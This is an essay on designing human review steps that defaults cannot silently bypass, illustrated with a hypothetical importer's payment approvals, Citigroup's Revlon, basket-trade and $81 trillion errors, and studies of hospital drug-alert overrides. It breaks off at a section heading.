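# How to design human review steps that defaults cannot silently bypass

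## What a review step is and how a system can proceed without one

A review step is a point where an automated process should wait for a person to examine a proposed action and decide on it. Banks put review steps in front of large transfers, hospitals put them between a doctor's order and the pharmacy, and programmers put them in front of AI agents that can delete data. They do this because the machine will sometimes be wrong, and some mistakes are hard or impossible to reverse. Whether the person gets to decide depends a good deal on the default, which is what the system does if nobody changes a setting or answers a question.

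A hypothetical furniture importer uses accounting software to pay its suppliers. The software prepares an $80,000 transfer to a timber company. The importer requires its finance manager to review any payment above $10,000, so the software holds the transfer for her.

### The parts of a review step

That short wait has six parts. The trigger, here the $10,000 threshold, selects the payment for review. The pause keeps the money in the account; if the bank is already moving it when the manager gets her notice, she is only being informed. The information on her screen shows the payee, the amount, the account number and the invoice behind the payment. The fourth part is the manager herself, who needs the authority to refuse. If every refusal brings a call from an angry director, she lacks that authority even with a "reject" button on her screen. The last two parts are her decision and a record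 of it with her name and the time.

The last part of a review step is a rule for what happens if the reviewer makes no decision, perhaps because she is ill or the request went to her spam folder. This rule exists even if nobody has written it down, because software that gets no answer about a payment will still either hold it or send it.

### How a payment gets past the reviewer

In the simplest failure, nothing triggers the review. The timber company might split its bill into nine parts of about $8,900 each, or a clerk might enter the payment as a refund when the policy covers only invoices. Either way, the manager never sees the payment and has no reason to look for it.

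A system can also treat silence as approval. Suppliers complained about late payments last year, so the importer set the software to release any payment that gets no response within 24 hours. The manager is away on Thursday, so the payment goes out on Friday without review.

A system can also skip a review by reusing an old approval. In March, a manager might tick "don't ask again for this supplier" for a timber company. In October, a fraudster persuades a clerk to change the company's bank details, and the software sends $80,000 to the new account without asking the manager, because of the setting she chose in March. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every access to every object should be checked for authority, and that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They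 were concerned with changes in who holds authority, but reusing an approval can be just as harmful when the facts have changed. In this example, the manager's permission was genuine, but she gave it for a different bank account.

Suppose instead that the request does reach her and she reads it carefully. The screen shows the correct supplier name and amount but not that the account number changed on Tuesday, so she could not have caught the fraud from that screen.

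On another day the account change is there in plain text, but this is the fortieth request since lunch, the other thirty-nine were fine, and she clicks "approve" before reading that line. Three overlapping terms describe this kind of failure. Habituation is the fading of attention to a warning that someone has seen many times. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many routine ones. It closely resembles what medical researchers call alert fatigue, in which, as *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* puts it, clinicians override numerous alerts that they consider irrelevant. Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A green "low risk" label next to the transfer would encourage this bias, which researchers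 have tested in radiologists, among others.

Finally, time or volume can make refusal impractical even when the manager is formally free to refuse. If three hundred requests arrive at half past four and the bank's cut-off is at five, the manager has six seconds for each. Friction, the time, effort or attention an interface demands before an action goes through, can have the same result if refusing involves more of it than approving. For example, approving might take one click, while refusing takes a written justification and a phone call to the supplier.

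### Why the audit log can still look correct

A silent bypass happens when the process passes a review step without real review and nothing alerts the people responsible. Every failure above can be silent, though for different reasons, and most are hard to find in the approval log.

| Failure | Likely log entry | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The step never triggers | An ordinary payment that needed no approval | A comparison of all payments with the policy, adding up small ones to the same payee |
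| Silence counts as consent | "Approved", unless the software has a separate status for timeouts | The separate status, and someone who reads it |
| A saved setting supplies the answer | "Approved" or "pre-approved", under the manager's name | The date of her permission set beside the date of the account change |
| The reviewer sees the wrong information | A genuine approval | A stored copy of the screen she saw |
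| The reviewer approves by reflex | A genuine approval | Time spent per request; deliberately planted errors |
| Time or volume rules out refusal | Genuine approvals, seconds apart | Requests per reviewer per hour, and how often anyone refuses |

When a trigger is missing, a review times out or a setting is stale, no one is at the screen. A well-built log can reveal timeouts and stale settings because the software can record that no click arrived. Reflex approvals and approvals based on bad information are harder to detect, because the log correctly shows that the manager approved the payment at 14:32, and the failure happened before the click. Under time pressure, the reviewer usually knows that she is not reviewing, but the bypass becomes silent when no one acts on her complaint or she stops complaining.

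The log also lacks the most important number, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a review step stops. Nobody can calculate it from approvals alone, because the entries do not mark which payments were wrong. Someone has to plant known errors or trace losses back to the requests they came from. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that logs could substitute for prevention because a clever attacker can undo the records of tampering, but the importer's log is misleading even though nobody has tampered with it.

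### Soft stops, hard stops and forcing functions

Designers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for making review steps harder to skip from medicine. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe soft stops as messages that usually require only an acknowledgement before the user continues. A hard stop blocks a potentially dangerous order, or allows it only after a significant further action such as consulting a pharmacist.

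Definitions of a hard stop vary. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines it as any alert to which the prescriber must respond before moving forward. A box with the single question "Are you in compliance? Yes/No" would qualify, even though a person in a hurry can get past it alone in under a second. For review, it is more useful to define a hard stop strictly, as a block that the person doing the task cannot override alone. A soft stop is a warning that this person can dismiss and continue, and the override rate is the share of warnings that users dismiss this way. For the importer, a message that the supplier's bank details changed three days ago, with a "continue" button, is a soft stop, while holding the transfer until a second manager has telephoned the supplier is a hard stop.

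A hard stop belongs to a wider family that engineers call forcing functions, designs that make the next step impossible until a condition is met. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, gives the example of the car that will not shift out of "park" until the driver presses the brake, a response to accidents in the 1980s in which Audis lurched forwards or backwards. Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, mention cars that will not start with the fuel cap off, so that nobody drives away with the nozzle still in the tank. They take over three types from the design theorist Donald Norman:

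- An interlock allows actions only in the right order. The "approve" button stays grey until the manager has opened the invoice.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody ends it too early. The request stays on the screen until she has entered a decision.
- A lockout bars one dangerous action and leaves the rest alone. The software sends nothing to an account number less than three days old.

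Wan and Bolton rank interlocks as the most restrictive forcing functions and lockouts as the least, and they recommend the least restrictive forcing function that prevents the error in question. They worry about resilience, because people often rescue a system by doing something its designers never thought of, and a forcing function takes away some of that freedom. If the timber company's old bank fails and the importer has to pay a new account today or lose the shipment, the three-day lockout will make the importer lose it.

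The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy*, a ranking of measures against medical error, lists forcing functions among the "stronger" actions and double checks among the "weaker" ones. This is awkward for anyone who relies on human review, because a second person looking over a proposed action is a double check. A forcing function can ensure that the manager sees the question, for example by making her open the invoice or type the last four digits of the account number, but it cannot make her think about what she sees or types.

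### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the standard source for the principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their rule for stored information was to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Programs and users have no access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which it grants access. Applied to review steps, the principle means that an action does not happen if permission is missing, the reviewer does not respond, or an error occurs.

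Saltzer and Schroeder's argument rests on how mistakes are noticed. The importer's software could send a large payment only after the manager approves it. If a bug loses her approvals, suppliers go unpaid and complain within days, so the bug gets fixed soon. The software could instead send every payment unless she objects. If a bug loses her objections, all the payments go out, and the ones she objected to look exactly like the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder describe this second kind of error as "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

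Saltzer and Schroeder paired the rule with others that bear on review. One is separation of privilege, under which a mechanism needs two keys that different people can hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat it. Another is psychological acceptability, which requires an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly. A default that blocks too much will make the protection harder to use, and staff will look for a way around it. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Holding a supplier's money for a day is a safe failure, but holding a drug that a patient needs within the hour may not be.

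### Why defaults carry so much weight

Research on defaults suggests that the choice of default matters even when the manager can always step in and change the outcome. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three explanations. The first is ease, since leaving the default in place takes no effort. The second is implied endorsement, since people assume the designer recommends the pre-selected option. The third is inertia, which they call "endowment", since people treat the default as the existing state of affairs and are reluctant to give it up.

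Organ donation is the usual classroom example of how defaults affect choices. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register to become donors with countries where everyone is a donor unless they register an objection. Between 4 and 28 percent of people counted as consenting in the opt-in countries, compared with 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the other opt-out countries. They also ran an online experiment with 161 people, in which 42 percent agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82 percent when they had to opt out. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain only a small part of the gap.

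Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues later pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. An opt-out default raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied greatly between datasets. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones.

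Researchers dispute how far to trust such averages. Journals publish striking results more readily, which inflates pooled figures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found, if anything, that larger effects were missing, though they advised caution because the studies they pooled differed so much. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a much broader collection of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. After their adjustment, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43, and they judged the evidence for that group undecided. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average comes largely from assuming that true effects are spread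 symmetrically, with half of them negative, when 91 percent of the observed effects were positive. That seems a fair criticism of the near-zero average, but it does not show that the old average was right. A designer can reasonably expect many people to leave a default alone, and should measure how many do so in the system at hand.

Organ donation data also help show how much a default "yes" means. The near-total consent rates in opt-out countries count everyone who never objected, including people who never considered the question. Johnson and Goldstein found that the opt-out advantage shrank to about 16 percent when they compared actual donations instead of consent. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, followed six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and found a 7 percent rise in deceased donors that was not statistically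 significant.

Part of the reason is that families carry out a second review at the bedside. According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026), families in England and the Netherlands refuse donation in more than half of the cases where consent is presumed only because the person never registered a choice. Dutch families generally agree when the person had registered a "yes". They can tell the difference because the Dutch register lists people who never replied under "No objection", a separate category from "Yes, I want to be a donor". The importer's log would have recorded both groups as "approved", its only status.

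## Citigroup's payment and trading errors, 2020 to 2024

The furniture importer is invented, but Citigroup has made real errors of the same kind. In August 2020 it sent about $894 million of its own money to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. In May 2022 a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order thousands of times that size. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Each error passed at least one review step. Banks seldom describe such errors in public, and the details of these came out only because Citigroup sued to recover the Revlon money, two regulators published their findings on the share sale, and the Financial Times saw an internal account of the $81 trillion entry.

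### The Revlon payment, August 2020

In 2016 Revlon took out a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders. Citibank, part of Citigroup, administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the later lawsuit in New York, described what went wrong, and the Second Circuit adopted his account almost word for word in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

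On 11 August 2020, five of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five their interest up to that day and, for administrative convenience, decided to pay all the lenders interest at the same time. The interest came to about $7.8 million (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). Revlon did not have to repay any principal, the sum originally borrowed, for another three years.

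Citibank managed its loans with a program called Flexcube, which had no simple way to enter this transaction. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Flexcube would calculate the interest owed to every lender, and the staff would divert the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no money leaves the bank. The staff therefore had to stop more than 99 percent of the payment on the screen from going out.

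Flexcube released every payment as a wire by default because most payments in the program went to outside parties. To suppress the default and keep the principal inside the bank, a user had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the screen as the court saw it. The user had pointed PRINCIPAL to an internal ledger account, under an instruction to overwrite the default settlement, but had not selected FRONT or FUND. The screen looked correct to anyone who did not know that all three fields were required.

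Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. A "maker" typed the instructions, a "checker" verified them, and an "approver", a senior manager in Delaware, gave final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank business. Judge Furman found that all three believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough by itself.

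Flexcube then displayed a final warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give an amount. The staff expected funds to leave, since the interest had to reach the lenders. The same warning would have appeared if they had filled in all three fields correctly, so it could not help them tell a right payment from a wrong one. A warning that included the total would have shown about $902 million, more than a hundred times the amount they expected.

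Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Revlon's finances were so bad that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, which gave the lenders a strong reason to keep the full repayment. Some agreed to return about $385 million, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 Judge Furman ruled that those lenders could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects a creditor who is mistakenly paid a genuine debt. The Second Circuit vacated his judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

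### Why three reviewers were not three checks

The case for six-eye review rests on multiplying the reviewers' error rates. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong payment in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same wrong payment one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the whole team has learned a wrong rule about the software, and that a team with the wrong rule always approves the payment. The probability that the payment gets through becomes

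0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about one in twenty, which is some fifty times worse. A fourth reviewer from the same team would barely help, since the result only falls from 0.051 to 0.050. In general, if s is the chance of a shared false belief, m is each reviewer's ordinary miss rate and n is the number of reviewers, the chance of failure is s + (1 − s)mⁿ. That can never drop below s, however many people the bank adds.

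Testing the reviewers one at a time would hide the problem. Across many such teams, a single reviewer would miss 14.5 percent of planted errors. A manager who cubed that figure would expect 0.3 percent of errors to get past all three reviewers, but the true share is 5.1 percent. To detect the shared belief, the manager has to give all three the same planted errors and count how often they all miss the same one.

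Changing what one reviewer looks at reduces the chance of failure far more than adding a reviewer. Suppose the third person compares the outgoing payment with the money Revlon has sent, without opening the Flexcube form, and still misses one error in ten. The wrong rule about the fields no longer affects this person, and the chance of failure falls to 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6 percent. Citibank could have made that comparison on the day. At 4:54 that afternoon, it had received Revlon's funds for the interest payments but nothing for the principal.

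On 11 August 2020 all three approvers actually held the false belief, so the chance of it was 100 percent rather than 5 percent, and they had no chance of catching this error by inspecting the fields. Even a rested, attentive reviewer who believed that one field was enough would have approved the payment.

### The basket trade, 2 May 2022

The share sale happened at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the group's London trading company, on the morning of a British bank holiday. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market conduct, investigated it, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. Most of what follows comes from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

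A trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a first step in offsetting the desk's risk from a client deal. A spreadsheet tool that could have built the list of shares was out of service, so the trader entered the order directly in PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepted a basket's size in either of two fields, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 share orders with a total value of $444 billion.

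The trader did check the size. PTE had a field that multiplied the number of units by a reference price, taken by default from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which apart from the minus sign was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. The check might have worked if the software had left the field blank or blocked the order until it had a price. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults concerns permissions, but it also applies to data. When a price is missing, the software should not place the order or display a figure that resembles the right one.

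PTE then compared the basket with its limits, which were either hard or soft stops (regulators call them hard and soft blocks). It listed every breach in a single pop-up, which ran to 711 lines for this basket, 65 of them for hard blocks. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, and the software did not require the trader to scroll through the other 39 screenfuls. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override.

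The most useful line would have been the one about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the same missing market data, showed only a message that the value could not be found. A trader who read all 711 lines would still have seen a warning that a single order exceeded $2 billion, which would have been a strong hint that the basket was too large, since it was meant to total $58 million.

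PTE cancelled the orders that had broken a hard limit and displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" box for the others. This box did include a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

That click shows that displaying the amount, which the last warning before the Revlon payment did not do, is not always enough to stop an error. The amount on the trader's screen was more than three thousand times too large, but the trader had just seen a field that seemed to confirm the right size and had just dismissed a long list of warnings.

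Some evidence suggests that traders were used to dismissing that list. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the pop-up during a smaller incident, and afterwards explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. This is only one trader's account, and Citigroup was poorly placed to check whether traders were overriding warnings out of good judgement or habit. In August 2020 its internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of PTE's soft limits were appropriate in the region that included London.

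The lack of a hard limit on the basket's total value mattered more than the pop-up. London's hard limits applied only to individual orders, blocking any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed these limits averaged about $670 million each. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on basket totals since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The bank had never extended it to London, and both regulators concluded that it would have stopped the entire basket. The FCA found that another existing control would also have stopped it. That control blocked orders larger than 95 percent of a share's average daily trading, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that went straight to the market, and this basket went through a trading algorithm.

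### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

Accounts of the incident differ on whether Citigroup's controls blocked $248 billion and let $196 billion through, or blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. Both pairs of figures are correct because they describe different points on the order's route. The FCA's breakdown follows.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
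| Cancelled by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on from PTE | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart, the system that ran the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks in PTE stopped $248 billion and let $196 billion through. CitiSmart then rejected another $7 billion, which raised the total stopped to $255 billion and left $189 billion. The FCA's press statement uses the later pair of figures. The CitiSmart rejections were partly luck, since those seven orders failed because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. There were 65 hard-block warnings but 58 cancelled orders, presumably because some orders broke both hard limits. The FCA does not explain why its last figure is slightly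 lower than the $26 billion left after subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than one percent of what CitiSmart had accepted, before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had chosen an algorithm that cuts orders into small pieces and spreads them over the day. This was an ordinary way to get a fair price and was not designed as a safeguard, but it gave people about fourteen minutes to notice the error.

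The staff responsible for monitoring orders did not notice the error. The team that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. It was also on scheduled leave, and at 08:48, eight minutes before the order, it had handed over its duties to a desk that usually looked after outside clients. Within six seconds of the order, that desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. The alerts were for information only, so trading continued without anyone having to review them. As European share prices fell, staff on the desk telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although their own monitoring screen showed it.

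A separate risk team relied on software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team wrote to the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Staff had also weakened an automatic control. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent because of the turbulence at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On 2 May 2022 CitiSmart suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at the old setting. The bank had made a reasonable exception but kept it for two years after the reason for it had passed, the same mistake the importer's manager made when she ticked "don't ask again".

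The trader found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a different system that measured the desk's overall risk, expecting to see a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

By then a broad index of European shares outside Britain had dropped just over 4 percent within five minutes. The regulators say the fall coincided with the sales, but not that the sales caused it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million. Both fines reflect a 30 percent discount for settling.

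### $81 trillion in place of $280, April 2024

The largest of the three errors by dollar amount did the least damage. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reprints the Financial Times report that first made it public. In mid-March 2024, Citigroup had to make four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations blocked them. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in the system, and the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used.

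The employee entered the wrong amount. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, missed the error, and the bank approved the transaction for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the entry appeared in the accounts, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

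The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the incident, reported that the amount field on the backup screen came prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete and did not. Euronews (2025) also reported this but credited the Financial Times, so the two reports amount to one source. Citigroup has confirmed an "inputting error" between two of its ledger accounts but has not mentioned the zeros in its published statements.

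The arithmetic also does not settle whether the pre-filled field caused the error, since adding 15 zeros to 280 gives 280 quadrillion, not 81 trillion. The amounts of the four separate payments and the way the field treated cents or currencies are not public, so the zeros may well explain the error even though this calculation does not produce the exact figure. It seems fair to treat the account of the pre-filled field as credible but reported by only one newsroom.

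Citigroup told Lake that "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed", and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is plausible, because the entry moved a number between two internal accounts, a payment leaving the bank would have had to pass further steps, and the sum was more than 500 times the bank's market value of about $150 billion.

But the reply depends on the amount being absurdly large. If the same screen had turned $280 into $280,000, the bank could easily have made the payment, and the jump in its balances would have been much harder to spot. The Revlon payment, about $900 million, did leave the bank. The controls that Citigroup had in mind were also never tested, because the third employee caught the entry first.

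In April 2024, a Citigroup wealth-management employee pasted an account number into the dollar-amount field and almost credited a customer with about $6 billion, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. The bank noticed the error on the next business day. According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citigroup had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. In these cases, the bank processed a wrong amount but was able to recover it. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of that size were unusual among American banks. However, banks do not have to report them, so there are no public figures for comparison, and nobody outside Citigroup can calculate what share of errors its reviewers catch.

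### Repairs

**Inaction should be safe.** In Flexcube, leaving two fields unset sent $894 million out of the bank. If the default had been to hold money with no stated destination, the same mistake would have left some lenders waiting for their interest until they complained. Similarly, the amount field on the backup screen should start empty, and the software should not accept it until someone fills it in. PTE should not have valued a basket without a price.

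If Flexcube withheld payments by default, staff would have to confirm the release of almost every one, since nearly all go to outsiders, and would soon do it without thinking. A narrower rule that held only payments exceeding what the borrower had sent in might work better. It would let most interest payments through but would have stopped the Revlon principal for review.

**A warning should show the amount and the destination.** "$902 million will leave the bank for Revlon's lenders" is a far better warning than "funds will leave the bank." But even a clear figure can achieve little at the end of a run of pop-ups, as when the trader clicked on a box that read $196 billion. The software could also require the reviewer to type the expected total, taken from the client's instruction and not from the screen, and block the transaction if the two figures disagreed. All three errors would have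 produced a mismatch, since the expected figures were $7.8 million, $58 million and $280. However, people in a hurry will copy whatever number they can find, and none of these cases tests the idea.

People caught two of the errors by seeing their effects, rather than by rereading the original entries. The trader saw the desk's total risk, and the third employee in 2024 saw the bank's balances. A reviewer who looks at the result of a transaction may catch a mistake that everyone who looked at the form missed.

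**Hard blocks should be separate from soft ones.** PTE mixed 65 serious warnings with 646 lesser ones, and the FCA criticised the bank for putting them all in one box that a trader could clear without reading. A short, separate notice of the hard blocks would have been easier to take in. PTE also removed 58 orders that were too large for any trader to send, but still offered to trade the other 291 in the basket. That many oversized orders most likely meant the whole basket was wrong, so it would have been safer to hold it until a second person had looked at it. Such a hard stop also delays legitimate work, a trade-off that hospitals have studied in trials.

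Controls should include limits on totals. Within two weeks of the basket trade, Citigroup gave London a hard limit of $4 billion on the value of a basket. It also cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the block based on average daily trading to orders that went through the algorithm, and returned the price control to 5 percent. After the errors of April 2024, it set up a companywide tool to vet large and unusual payments.

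These limits would stop a repeat of the $444 billion basket but would do less about smaller mistakes. A limit of $4 billion is still almost seventy times the intended trade, and it could let through a basket of $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup actually sold that morning. Soft warnings, limits on single orders, or a comparison with the client's instruction have to catch errors in that range.

Changes to limits also need oversight, because a limit that traders can raise by themselves is only a soft stop. On another Citigroup system, which produced price quotes for clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's rules required. They did not know that they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes were increases.

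Controls can also be disabled by accident. In January 2021 technicians switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug also disabled further controls, including the one against duplicate orders. Nobody at the bank noticed for four months, because a disabled control raises no alarms. In May an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one share. The system had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped them. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the bank for testing its systems one by one and never sending a trade through all of them in sequence. Sending a deliberately wrong order through a test copy of the whole chain would have shown which controls still worked.

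## Hospital drug alerts that stop the order and alerts that only warn

Clinicians often dismiss drug alerts, much as a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 alerts with one click, but hospitals have studied the problem far more closely. Researchers have reviewed patients' charts to find out how often doctors were right to dismiss a warning. They have also randomly assigned clinicians to weaker or stronger alerts and recorded what each group prescribed.

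### From order to alert

In a hospital with computerized order entry, a doctor picks a drug and a dose on a screen. The software checks the order against a database of known dangers and the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs and laboratory results. If the order matches a rule, the software shows a warning before the order goes through.

HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a hard-stop alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, or ordered either drug for a patient already on the other. The antibiotic makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

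A drug alert is only as reliable as the patient record it draws on. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed a clinician who kept getting allergy warnings about opioids. Opioids make many people itch, and someone had long ago recorded the itching as an allergy, so every new opioid order set off the alert.

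### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a much-cited review of 17 papers, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

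Many of these overrides were appropriate. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, pharmacists and physicians checked overrides against charts and guidelines and judged from 29.4 to 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study. One study of outpatient prescribing shows how much the type of alert matters. The last column of the table below multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

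| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose for patients with weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors dismissed allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. The hospital should probably show fewer allergy alerts and make kidney alerts harder to dismiss, but a manager could not tell this from the override rates alone. The percentages do not apply to other hospitals. Across the studies, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent, partly because each research team wrote its own criteria.

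A single override rarely hurts anyone. The 2006 review reprinted as *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE* cites three studies in which 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overridden alerts preceded an adverse event, and reviewers thought few of those events were preventable. Doctors almost always see nothing bad happen after they dismiss a warning, which helps explain why overriding becomes a habit.

It is hard to establish whether that habit amounts to alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians ignore one type more often than it deserves, they may have misjudged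 the danger, or the alert may explain it badly. Ray and colleagues would diagnose fatigue from a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, so a hospital can detect it only if it starts measuring before fatigue sets in.

Hospitals also find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including members of the committees that approve alerts. One committee member described a tendency to think that "over alerting is better than under alerting". A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20 percent of the time, and admitted that the team had fallen behind on checking old ones. Only four of roughly 444 clinicians answered the general invitation, so those interviewed may have had stronger feelings than most. As a safeguard, the hospital runs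 new alerts silently for a few weeks to collect data before any doctor sees them.

### A compulsory answer made no difference

Designers can require doctors to respond to warnings they might otherwise click past. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this approach on 1,963 clinicians between August 2006 and December 2007 in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert concerned warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (painkillers such as ibuprofen). One group saw the passive alert that came with the hospital's commercial software, and the other saw a custom version that required a response.

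The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug afterward. By that measure, 28 percent of the passive alerts (154 of 560) and 25 percent of the compulsory ones (114 of 464) succeeded. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the compulsory alert (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The compulsory alert could therefore have modestly reduced the odds of an inappropriate order or doubled them, but the trial gives designers no reason to expect an improvement.

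This custom alert would count as a hard stop under the looser definition, but the clinician could still get past it without anyone else's involvement, and the extra effort it required had no measurable benefit.

### A near-block worked, and four patients waited

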